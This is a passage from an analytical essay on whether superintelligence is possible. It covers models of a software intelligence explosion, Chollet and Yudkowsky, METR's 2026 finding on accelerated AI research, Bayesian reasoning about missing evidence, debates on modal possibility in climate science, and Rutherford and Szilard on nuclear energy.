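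A straight line can represent large gains, depending on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a given opponent's by about ten. Steady gains on that scale soon leave the opponent with no realistic chance. In both games, the line continued past the level of the best human players without bending. The survey is therefore evidence that machines need enormous increases in computing power to keep improving, which makes progress expensive, but it shows no sign of a barrier near human ability.

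Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, which is a narrower claim than that superintelligence is possible. It is the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. Some supporters of the hypothesis describe extreme growth. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of world population that fitted the data of its day but implied an infinite population by 2026, when the actual population is a little over eight billion.

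### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Research usually gets harder as a field matures. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014 only because companies kept adding people and money as the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that using machines as the researchers would not help, because the problems themselves are difficult, whoever works on them.

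That is true, but AI research has an unusual feature. A better AI system is also a better or cheaper researcher, so success adds to the workforce. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked in a 2025 paper whether this feedback could cause an intelligence explosion through software alone, with no new chips, and both are among the co-authors of Chan and colleagues, who put the question in mathematical form. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $E$ the amount of research effort. Then

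$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra research effort helps, and $\beta$ how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once machines do all the research, $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, because software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many artificial researchers run on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation gives the rate of growth, with $c$ a constant:

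$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The model already includes the drop in productivity that Thorstad describes, as $\beta$. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh that drop, which happens when the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

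Chan and colleagues give plenty of reasons to treat these numbers with caution. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for $r$ includes values below 1, and in one of them it runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The data come from years in which computing power also grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from chips. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise $r$. The equation also fails at the extreme, where it implies infinite progress in finite time.

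Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research, experiments might be the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report an analysis in which a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to tell whether they do. Training runs can also take three months or more.

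Neither obstacle limits machines to near-human ability. Even with $r$ below 1, $A$ in the equation keeps rising, though at a falling percentage rate, and a process that can be sped up only tenfold still becomes much faster. These arguments are reasons to expect superintelligence later, possibly much later.

### Is intelligence tied to its surroundings?

François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, gave a different reason for doubt in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised, and that a human brain, being adapted to human life, might not last a few days in the body of an octopus. Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. The essay's second argument was that intelligence depends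 on its surroundings, since children who grow up outside human culture do not develop normal human abilities. Chollet concluded that a "brain in a jar" could not become arbitrarily intelligent on its own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including all those without any patterns. In such a world a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is as likely as ever to land tails. The real world has patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. Yudkowsky's example is a rule that starts out knowing nothing about a coin and, after $M$ heads and $N$ tails, gives the next flip a probability of heads of

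$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

The rule soon learns the bias of any coin, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73%. But it would never learn that a sequence strictly alternates between heads and tails, which a person would notice at once. People are more general still, and can even work on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it. The theorem doesn't rule out something more general than people.

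Yudkowsky clearly has the better argument on this point. Chollet's argument about surroundings is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that far surpassed every human at Go in three days. It learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games. But Go is an ideal case, because the rules are known exactly and a computer can easily play millions of games. Chan and colleagues note that mathematics, programming and AI research share some of this advantage, since a machine can quickly test whether an attempt worked, while in biology the feedback may be slow, noisy and expensive. A machine that has to wait for cells to grow cannot learn about them as fast as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Chollet's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect uneven progress, with machines surpassing humans first in fields where results are easy to check.

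### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

By late 2026 there was direct evidence to set against these models. Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent August to October inside Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measurement, on an index that combines many benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it.

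The headline number makes the finding look firmer than it is. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks have clear answers, and if Chollet's argument is right, gains should be fastest on such tasks. Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic removed, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. In METR's favour, its team had not expected a substantial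 acceleration, so its expectations are unlikely to have biased it towards finding one.

Researchers themselves report larger gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them roughly four times as productive, but warns that this is probably an overestimate. If staff report working four times as fast while models improve only twice as fast, bottlenecks could explain the gap, but so could exaggeration.

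Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that people remained involved although machines had taken over some components. A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build their successors) was a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in between, but a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment. The difference between the two laboratories may also be real, which would fit METR's lower figure for the industry as a whole.

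METR's central estimate is twice the old rate of progress, at which two years' progress takes one year. This is well short of an explosion, a word Chan and colleagues use only for years of progress compressed into months or less. They judged in September that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed to set one off, though newer systems were probably getting close. Still, the evidence from 2026 counts against the view that diminishing returns were already bringing AI to a halt.

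### Direction, speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams, who describes "responsible AI scepticism", separates three predictions made by believers in imminent superintelligence. They expect that within a few years AI will automate AI research, that the feedback will produce machines far more capable than the best people, and that those machines will transform the world soon after they arrive. Williams holds that sceptics' best arguments are only against the predicted speed and scale of these changes, not their direction.

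Thorstad's arguments fit this description well. They are strong against the claim that intelligence will rise a thousandfold within eighteen months, but weak against the claim that a machine will slowly overtake people in one field after another over fifty years. Williams thinks the shared direction matters a great deal, and that sceptics have to allow for the chance that the believers are right about the rest when making collective decisions.

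AI could advance in the predicted direction without ever becoming superintelligent if machines levelled off slightly above the best experts in most fields and below them in the rest. But a sceptic who confidently expects that outcome would need a reason why progress should level off there, and diminishing returns and bottlenecks do not explain why it would stop at that particular point.

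## Does a lack of evidence that superintelligence is possible count against it?

Nobody has built a superintelligent machine, and no accepted theory of intelligence implies that one can exist. Some sceptics treat this as a reason for disbelief. People who worry about AI often answer that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. We can use Bayes' rule to work out when each argument is correct.

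### How much missing evidence is worth

Missing evidence counts against a hypothesis to the extent that the evidence would be expected if the hypothesis were true. Suppose someone thinks a hypothesis is 50% likely, and that a certain sign can appear only if it is true. Suppose also that, if it is true, the sign had a 20% chance of appearing by now. Out of 100 equally likely cases, the hypothesis is true in 50, and 40 of those have no sign. The other 50 have no sign either, so the hypothesis is true in 40 of the 90 cases without a sign, and its probability falls only to about 44%. If the sign had instead had a 95% chance of appearing, only 2.5 of the first 50 cases would lack it, and the probability would fall to 2.5 out of 52.5, or about 5%.

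With $p$ for the prior and $s$ for the chance of a sign by now if the hypothesis $H$ is true, the general formula is

$$P(H \mid \text{no sign}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

For any prior between 0 and 1, the result is lower than $p$ unless $s$ is zero. The slogan is therefore strictly false, since the absence of a sign that might have appeared is always some evidence against the hypothesis. But when the search was weak, $s$ is small and the drop is so slight that the slogan is true for practical purposes. For example, someone looking at a garden from an upstairs window would easily spot an elephant but would probably miss ants, so seeing neither is excellent evidence that there is no elephant and almost no evidence that there are no ants.

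If seeing the sign would raise a person's credence, looking and not seeing it must lower that credence, because their present credence has to equal the average of the credences they might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each result is. In the 20% example, there is a 10% chance of seeing the sign and becoming certain, and a 90% chance of seeing nothing and dropping to about 44%, which averages to the original 50%.

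The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan in a 2009 paper whose main example is fossils. If two species share a common ancestor, creatures intermediate between them probably once lived, and a fossil of such a creature would support common ancestry. Failing to find one therefore counts against common ancestry, but only slightly, because few animals leave fossils and people find few of those. Sober also discusses fishing, where the method of looking can determine what is found, since a net with a wide mesh catches no small fish however many are in the lake.

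Sober measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is important when a sign could appear even if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a sign has a 95% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 90% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio for its absence is then 5% divided by 10%, or one half, so its absence lowers a credence of 50% to 33%. If the sign could not appear when the hypothesis was false, its absence would lower that credence to about 5%.

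Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence of evidence counts only when people strongly expected to find some. Scientists who study the distant past seldom expect to find much, yet they routinely appeal to missing evidence. Brewer thinks they are right to, because the appeal gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. Bayes' rule can accommodate the practice, since weak evidence is still evidence, but Brewer's point is useful for AI because the value of $s$ has to be justified, and people who argue about missing evidence are often arguing about $s$.

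For the claim that superintelligence is physically possible, $s$ is small. Smartphones were physically possible in the Stone Age, but nobody then should have expected to see one. Even assuming a one in ten chance that some seventy years of AI research would have produced a superintelligent machine if one were possible, the failure to produce one would lower a 50% credence in the possibility only to 47%. The failure is stronger evidence against the claim that people will build one soon, though how much stronger depends on how one counts the years and the effort.

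If a general barrier kept machines near the human level, their performance should level off as they approach the best people, but in chess and Go it did not. This evidence is only moderately strong, because machines might beat everyone at board games and still meet a barrier in less orderly fields. Together with the human brain and the room that physics leaves for more computation, though, it provides evidence that superintelligence is possible, even though no one has built it.

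### Telepathic cats

A tougher sceptic may hold that a danger should not count until someone shows that it is possible. Winikoff (2017), then a professor of information science at the University of Otago, made this argument in an opinion piece. He wrote that human-level intelligence is possible because people have it, but nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible. He noted that computers face physical limits such as the speed of light, and that some problems have no algorithm while others have no efficient one. He thought that intelligence quite possibly has limits too, and compared it to a skydiver's speed, which stops rising at terminal velocity.

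Winikoff then separates real risks from speculative ones. A real risk is one we know is possible, usually because it has happened before, as asteroid impacts have. He argues that we don't know this about superintelligence, so "we could equally well worry about cats developing telepathy and taking over the world". He supports research into the limits of intelligence but opposes sounding an alarm, which he thinks distracts from pressing problems such as automation.

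Requiring a precedent is a mistake because everything happens for a first time. No two nuclear powers have ever fought an all-out nuclear war, yet nobody treats that danger like the possibility of telepathic cats. Science also establishes possibilities that no one has experienced. The philosopher John Norton gives the example of black holes. Physical theory establishes that a star can collapse into one and that a person who fell in could not get out, though no one has experienced almost any of what it describes here. Winikoff's word "usually" allows for such knowledge. But if theory can show that a risk is real, the brain and the physics of computation are relevant, and the lack of a precedent doesn't settle the question.

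Intelligence may well have a ceiling, as a skydiver's speed does, but the comparison gives no reason to expect that ceiling to be near the human level. A skydiver's terminal velocity depends on body shape and on the air. Skydivers fall much faster head first than lying flat, and in 2012 Felix Baumgartner fell faster than sound after jumping from a balloon 39 kilometres up, where the air is very thin.

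Nobody has demonstrated telepathy in cats or superintelligence in machines, but the two can still differ enormously in probability. Biologists know of no organ that would let a cat send or receive thoughts, and cats have made no progress toward telepathy over the past decade. Machines have gained one human ability after another, through methods that thousands of engineers use every day, and companies spend billions of dollars a year on improving them. Worrying "equally" about the two would mean ignoring all of this evidence and considering only the lack of a demonstration.

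Winikoff also relied on a survey of machine-learning researchers. Their combined answers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 45 years, and they considered explosive progress afterwards possible but improbable. Opinion has shifted since. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of them thought that, once machines could do most tasks better than people, there was at least an even chance of technological progress becoming over ten times faster within five years. A survey can't prove what is or isn't possible, but sceptics can no longer cite this group of experts to show that superintelligence is as far-fetched as telepathic cats.

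### An argument against every invention

In a 2026 video from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi gave a more specific reason for dismissing the danger. The prediction that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030 depends on recursive self-improvement. Hattiangadi objects that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to perform to build one smarter than people, and that anyone who knew how would have done it already. She concludes that the prediction is pure speculation and gives "no rational basis for concern".

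Olle Häggström, a mathematician at the same institute, replied in November in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026). He points out that the argument uses only one fact about superhuman AI, that it does not exist yet. The argument would therefore dismiss every future technology. Economists' long-range growth forecasts would have no rational basis, because new technology is the main source of the growth. Albert Einstein's August 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about atomic weapons would have had no rational basis either, and Ernest Rutherford would have been justified in calling atomic power "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

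Häggström is right that the argument would also rule out reasonable forecasts, but Hattiangadi could answer his examples. Economists can forecast growth without naming the inventions that will cause it because they rely on a long record of inventions arriving at a fairly steady rate. And by August 1939 physicists had already split the uranium nucleus, so Einstein's letter described a mechanism that people partly understood. Hattiangadi could therefore say that a forecast is reasonable if it has a track record or a known mechanism behind it, and that forecasts of superintelligence have neither. But this would be a different argument, since it wouldn't require forecasters to specify the exact operations, and it would depend on whether AI has a suitable record or mechanism.

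Training is a mechanism of a kind for building superintelligence. Engineers who train a neural network don't know in advance what operations it will perform. They choose a way of measuring success and a procedure that adjusts the network bit by bit to do better. The people who trained networks to label photographs could not have written down the steps for telling a dog from a wolf. Farmers likewise bred larger cattle for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Not knowing the operations that superintelligence would require is therefore a weak reason to think that nobody will find them. It is uncertain whether today's training methods will work far beyond the human level, where people may struggle even to judge which answers are better. That is a fair reason to put less credence in any date as near as 2030.

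Häggström finds Hattiangadi's conclusion ambiguous. She might mean that the probability of such a machine by 2030 is negligible, but this does not follow from her premise, since people often succeed within a few years at things they did not know how to do when they began. Or she might mean that people should ignore the possibility however probable it is. That would be very strange, because all evidence about the probability would then be irrelevant, including evidence that favoured the sceptic.

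He adds that refusing to think about a technology before it exists amounts to learning by trial and error. That has mostly worked well, since when one inventor dies in a crash, others can learn from it. It would fail with a machine whose first serious malfunction killed everybody. This is a reason to think that waiting for a demonstration could be unusually dangerous here, though it isn't evidence that such a machine is possible.

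### Predicting an invention and making it

Hattiangadi's argument resembles an older and better one. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that no scientific method can predict the future growth of knowledge, because anyone who could state today what scientists will first discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. Nassim Nicholas Taleb illustrated the argument in *The Black Swan* (2007), in a passage that Häggström likes to quote. A Stone Age planner forecasting the future must foresee the wheel or miss most of what matters, but a planner who can describe a wheel is already well on the way to building one.

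The argument counts against predicting a discovery in detail, but not against predicting that something will meet a given description. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon within the decade, before anyone had designed the lander. A Stone Age planner could have correctly guessed, without picturing a wheel, that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them. "Superintelligence" is such a description, because it is defined by performance alone.

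Popper's argument also applies to the sceptic. Anyone who says confidently that nobody will find a way to build superintelligence is claiming to know what future researchers will fail to discover, which is also knowledge about future knowledge. Häggström notes that Taleb uses the example of the wheel to recommend humility about forecasts, whereas Hattiangadi uses the same idea to dismiss a concern outright. Humility should move people's credence away from 0 as well as away from 1.

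### Can anything test the claim?

Critics also complain that nothing could show believers in superintelligence to be wrong. Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher, comes close to this charge in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). He blames the AI field's habit of bold prediction partly on vague theoretical assumptions, and partly on the worldviews of people with a stake in the field and the temptation to exploit the turmoil around AI. Vague claims are easy to defend because believers can say that a predicted breakthrough is late when it fails to arrive.

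Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. The claim that superintelligence is physically possible is not falsifiable, because no number of failed attempts to build it would contradict the claim. The sceptic's denial is, since a single superintelligent machine would refute it. But an unfalsifiable claim can still be likely. For example, no observation could rule out life elsewhere in the universe, and astronomers reasonably take that possibility seriously.

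Bayes' rule supports a better version of the complaint. If no possible observation would lower a person's credence in superintelligence, then no observation can raise it either, because their present credence must equal the probability-weighted average of their possible later credences. A believer who never counts delays as evidence against superintelligence therefore can't cite advances as evidence for it. Similarly, a sceptic who decides after each new success that the task never required intelligence can't cite failures as evidence against superintelligence.

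On this view, a test is any observation to which the two sides give different probabilities in advance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that believers give a 70% chance and sceptics a 20% chance that each doubling in the quality of AI software will take less time than the last until the end of 2028. If this happens, the odds should move towards the believers by a factor of 3.5 (70% divided by 20%). If it does not, they should move towards the sceptics by a factor of about 2.7 (80% divided by 30%). Evidence of a ceiling would be a more direct test. If machines reached the level of the best people in many fields at once, then stopped improving in all of them despite new methods and far more computation, the case for a barrier near the human level would become much stronger.

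Public arguments about AI risk already depend largely on claims of this sort. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down arguments by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, but seldom about present facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, describe current technology in much the same way, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They differ over how fast machines will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

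Forecasts about the speed of progress can be checked when their dates arrive. It is much harder to test whether people could recover from the failure of a superintelligent machine, because a full-scale test would itself risk a failure they couldn't recover from. So evidence about what machines can do will probably arrive well before evidence about how dangerous the most capable ones are. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but any group would face the same difficulty.

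### Two standards for what counts as possible

Winikoff wants proof that a danger is possible before anyone worries about it. Others reply that nobody has ruled superintelligence out, so people should prepare for it. Climate scientists faced a similar choice when deciding which futures to present to governments, and the philosopher Gregor Betz named both policies.

Curry (2010), a climate scientist, explains the two approaches. Under modal inductivism, which Betz also calls modal verificationism, a statement about the future counts as possible only if people can infer from what they already know that it is possible. Under modal falsificationism, people first think up as many scenarios as they can, by any means. They then rule out those that contradict what they know, and the rest count as possible.

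In *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises* (2009), Betz argued that the third report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had implicitly followed modal inductivism and that this approach was badly flawed. Modal inductivism leaves out catastrophes that may well be possible but that nobody has yet derived from a model. Betz thought it therefore conflicted with the climate treaty, which contains a version of the precautionary principle saying that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delay where serious damage threatens. Curry dislikes the precautionary principle, but still found the argument for including a "barely feasible" worst case compelling.

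The ozone hole illustrates the flaw. From 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and their models predicted a slow, modest thinning. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds. A list of dangers that scientists had shown to be possible would have included gradual thinning, but not the hole. Betz suggests that climate simulations may be most useful for "foreseeing future ozone-holes", that is, for giving people ideas about possible surprises.

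Modal falsificationism would have put the ozone hole on the list, but it would put nearly everything else there too. Betz faced a mild form of this problem in *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009). Climate science could not find a firm upper bound on future warming, so very extreme temperatures stayed on the list. He kept the method and concluded that governments should cut emissions even more drastically. That may be sensible for warming, but it is not for feline telepathy. Zoologists can call telepathic cats wildly implausible, but someone can always imagine an undiscovered sense that no experiment has excluded, so governments would have to prepare for them if being on the list were enough to demand action.

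Such a list also contains dangers that call for opposite actions. Building superintelligence might kill everyone, but refusing to build it might leave people helpless against a plague that only superintelligence could stop. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), Betz discusses arguments of this form, in which one person rejects a plan because it might end in disaster and another replies that the alternative might end equally badly. Betz regards both arguments as weak and preliminary because each rests on only some of the possible effects.

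Betz's solution, proposed in *Varieties of Possibility* (2009) and *What's the worst case?* (2010), is to distinguish several types of possibility instead of treating it as all or nothing. For Betz, people verify a possibility when they show that it is consistent with what they know, which is less than showing that it will happen. They falsify it when they show that their knowledge rules it out. Many possibilities that people have described are neither verified nor falsified. Betz adds that planners should also expect some surprises that no one has described.

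Under this scheme, human-level machine intelligence is a verified possibility, at least for anyone who accepts that brains are physical. A machine somewhat better than the best people in most fields is arguably one too, since nothing known about physics or computation rules it out. People have suggested that machines will become a thousand times more intelligent within eighteen months, but no one has verified or excluded that possibility. Betz admits that the scheme has a drawback. The usual rules for decisions under uncertainty, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst case, require a single list of possible outcomes, so planners have to decide which types of possibility to include.

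### Ignorance and possibility

The philosopher Joel Katzav offers another way to exclude empty possibilities. His 2025 paper, *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, objects to the usual definition of an epistemic possibility as anything that people don't recognise as excluded by what they know. On that definition, the less a person knows, the more things are possible. Katzav imagines a six-year-old who wonders whether a neighbour's child has hacked an offline game of Minecraft while the computer was switched off. Nothing the six-year-old knows rules this out, but he or she knows far too little about hacking for that to mean much. A six-year-old who took such possibilities seriously would soon be worrying about endless others that were just as empty.

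Katzav therefore counts a claim about the future as possible only if nobody knows it to be false and it also fits what people know, at least roughly, about the circumstances and the laws or mechanisms of the system it concerns. Establishing a possibility requires showing that something like those circumstances and mechanisms could bring it about. Katzav's example is the idea that carbon dioxide from human activity will delay the next ice age. In the 1970s and 1980s, the available models were so crude that scientists were close to ignorant about specific delays, though they could not rule them out. Delays became serious possibilities only once better models, which represented the basic structure of the climate system, began to produce them.

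Telepathic cats fail this standard, because nothing resembling the known biology of cats would produce telepathy. Superintelligence does better, but how much better depends on what people know about intelligence. A sceptic can say that there is still no good theory of intelligence, so AI researchers are in the position of the early ice-age modellers. That comparison is reasonable for the most extreme predictions, but less convincing for a machine that moderately outperforms the best people in most fields. Engineers have a mechanism, training with large amounts of computation, that has already produced better-than-human performance in several fields, and they can run many copies of whatever it produces.

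Katzav also ranks possibilities by how remote they are, and he counts some ideas as only partial possibilities, which may deserve research before action. This reduces the main weakness of his standard, that it could miss a danger like the ozone hole if scientists didn't know the relevant mechanism. Chemists in 1980 knew that chlorine destroys ozone but did not know what happens on polar clouds, so a sudden ozone collapse over Antarctica could have counted as a partial possibility worth investigating.

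The mathematics behind this approach differs from probability in one important way. Write $\Pi(A)$ for the degree to which $A$ is possible, from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully possible. For two alternatives,

$$\Pi(A \cup B) = \max(\Pi(A), \Pi(B))$$

so possibilities do not add up as probabilities do. If ten climate models agree on an outcome that one of them had already shown to be fully possible, it is no more possible than before. Katzav considers this an advantage, because the models share assumptions and their agreement may reflect those assumptions instead of the climate. AI forecasters also read one another's work and share assumptions, and their agreement deserves some of the same suspicion.

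Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, argues that scientists lose too much by talking only about what is possible. Researchers use climate models to work out the pattern of warming that greenhouse gases produce, and then estimate how much of the observed warming has that pattern. If the models could show only what is possible, researchers could conclude from such studies only that humans have possibly warmed the planet. Refusing to give a probability can thus understate what people know, though giving one can also overstate it. Dethier also doubts that a set of models will reveal the extremes. Even if the models behaved like random draws from a normal distribution centred on the truth, it would take fourteen of them to have a 50% chance of including an outcome whose true probability is 5% or less.

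Katzav replies that Dethier has mistaken his objection. He accepts that all models simplify. His concern is that the models are themselves the main tool for judging the climate, so scientists often cannot tell what a model's past successes imply about its untested predictions. In models from around 2010, for instance, a major system of Atlantic currents would collapse this century only with about ten times as much fresh water as, by the best estimates, had caused such collapses in the past. This error was clearly large, but nobody knew how much it distorted the forecasts.

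Dethier has the stronger case about decisions. A government needs at least rough probabilities to divide a budget between the risks of an asteroid strike and a dangerous superintelligence. Knowing that both may be possible isn't enough, and ranking them by remoteness helps only a little, because a ranking doesn't show how much more remote one is than the other.

Katzav is right, though, that people can give two events the same low probability while knowing much more about one than the other. Scientists can give a supervolcanic eruption before 2100 a low probability because the geological record shows how rare such eruptions are. They know much less about whether the tall ice cliffs of Antarctica could collapse one after another and raise the sea substantially by then, because the evidence is limited and conflicting. The estimate for the volcano will probably be much the same in ten years,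 but an estimate for the ice cliffs, or for superintelligence by a given date, could rise or fall a great deal after a single year of research.

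## How reliable are expert verdicts that something cannot be done?

Nuclear energy is the best-known case in which expert estimates shifted that quickly. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor, and in 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. People who expect superintelligence often tell the story as a warning against trusting experts who call a technology impossible. The history is more complicated than the usual version, and it is only one case.

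### What Rutherford said

Accounts differ on what Rutherford said about atomic power at the British Association for the Advancement of Science meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *The Times* reported that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine", as quoted in a physics blog post, *Advent calendar #23* (2011). In *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), the remark covers only what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) cites a biography in which Rutherford says of commercial atomic energy, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". The claim about present means was true in 1933, but the one containing "ever" turned out to be false.

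Rutherford had good measurements behind him. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy for single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million succeeded. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, one success cost

$$10^8 \times 10^6 = 10^{14} \text{ electronvolts}$$

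which is about six million times the energy it released. Nobody has since turned such a beam into a power source, so the verdict has held for the method Rutherford was discussing.

Other physicists disagreed about whether nuclear energy could be harnessed. Badash and colleagues report that three American scientists, among them the physicist Isidor Rabi, supported Rutherford in the press, while Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, thought it was "purely a matter of marksmanship". In 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed. But in 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had described almost exactly what was needed, a reaction started by neutrons that would release more neutrons.

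The historian John Jenkin doubts that Rutherford meant what he said. *Advent calendar #23* quotes his argument that Rutherford was deliberately hiding, for as long as he could, the prospect of a devastating new weapon. Some of the evidence that Badash and colleagues collected fits this. Around 1930 Rutherford suggested to a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. However, in January 1936 he told a public audience that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", an odd thing to do if he wanted to conceal them. He had also told an old friend in a private letter that he slept soundly, because if atomic disintegration were feasible it should have happened long ago on so ancient a planet. He had no obvious reason to mislead a friend. (It had in fact happened. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon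 had sustained a chain reaction nearly two billion years ago.)

### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Nazi Germany for London, read about the speech in a newspaper. He recalled that he was crossing Southampton Row when he realized that if an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Two neutrons would split two nuclei, releasing four neutrons that would split four more, and after 80 doublings about $10^{24}$ nuclei would be splitting at once, as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium.

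Häggström, who cites the case in arguing against Hattiangadi, dates the idea to the day after the speech, as most accounts do. The historian Lisa Jardine, in *A Point of View*, points out that Szilard told the story in two ways. In one he had the idea at once, on 12 September, and in the other he thought about the problem for weeks, until early October. Jardine prefers the October version but says this is a guess.

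Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He suspected beryllium because the published atomic masses implied that its nucleus had enough energy to break apart. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium cannot sustain a chain reaction. When Szilard asked for support, the physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but some of the reactions it described relied on heavier forms of the neutron that nobody had observed.

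On 21 December 1938, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nuclei were splitting in two. When Szilard heard the news in January, he reinstated the patent. The physicists who had ignored him were right that the reactions he had proposed would not work, but they were wrong about the general idea of a chain reaction.

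### Fermi's ten per cent

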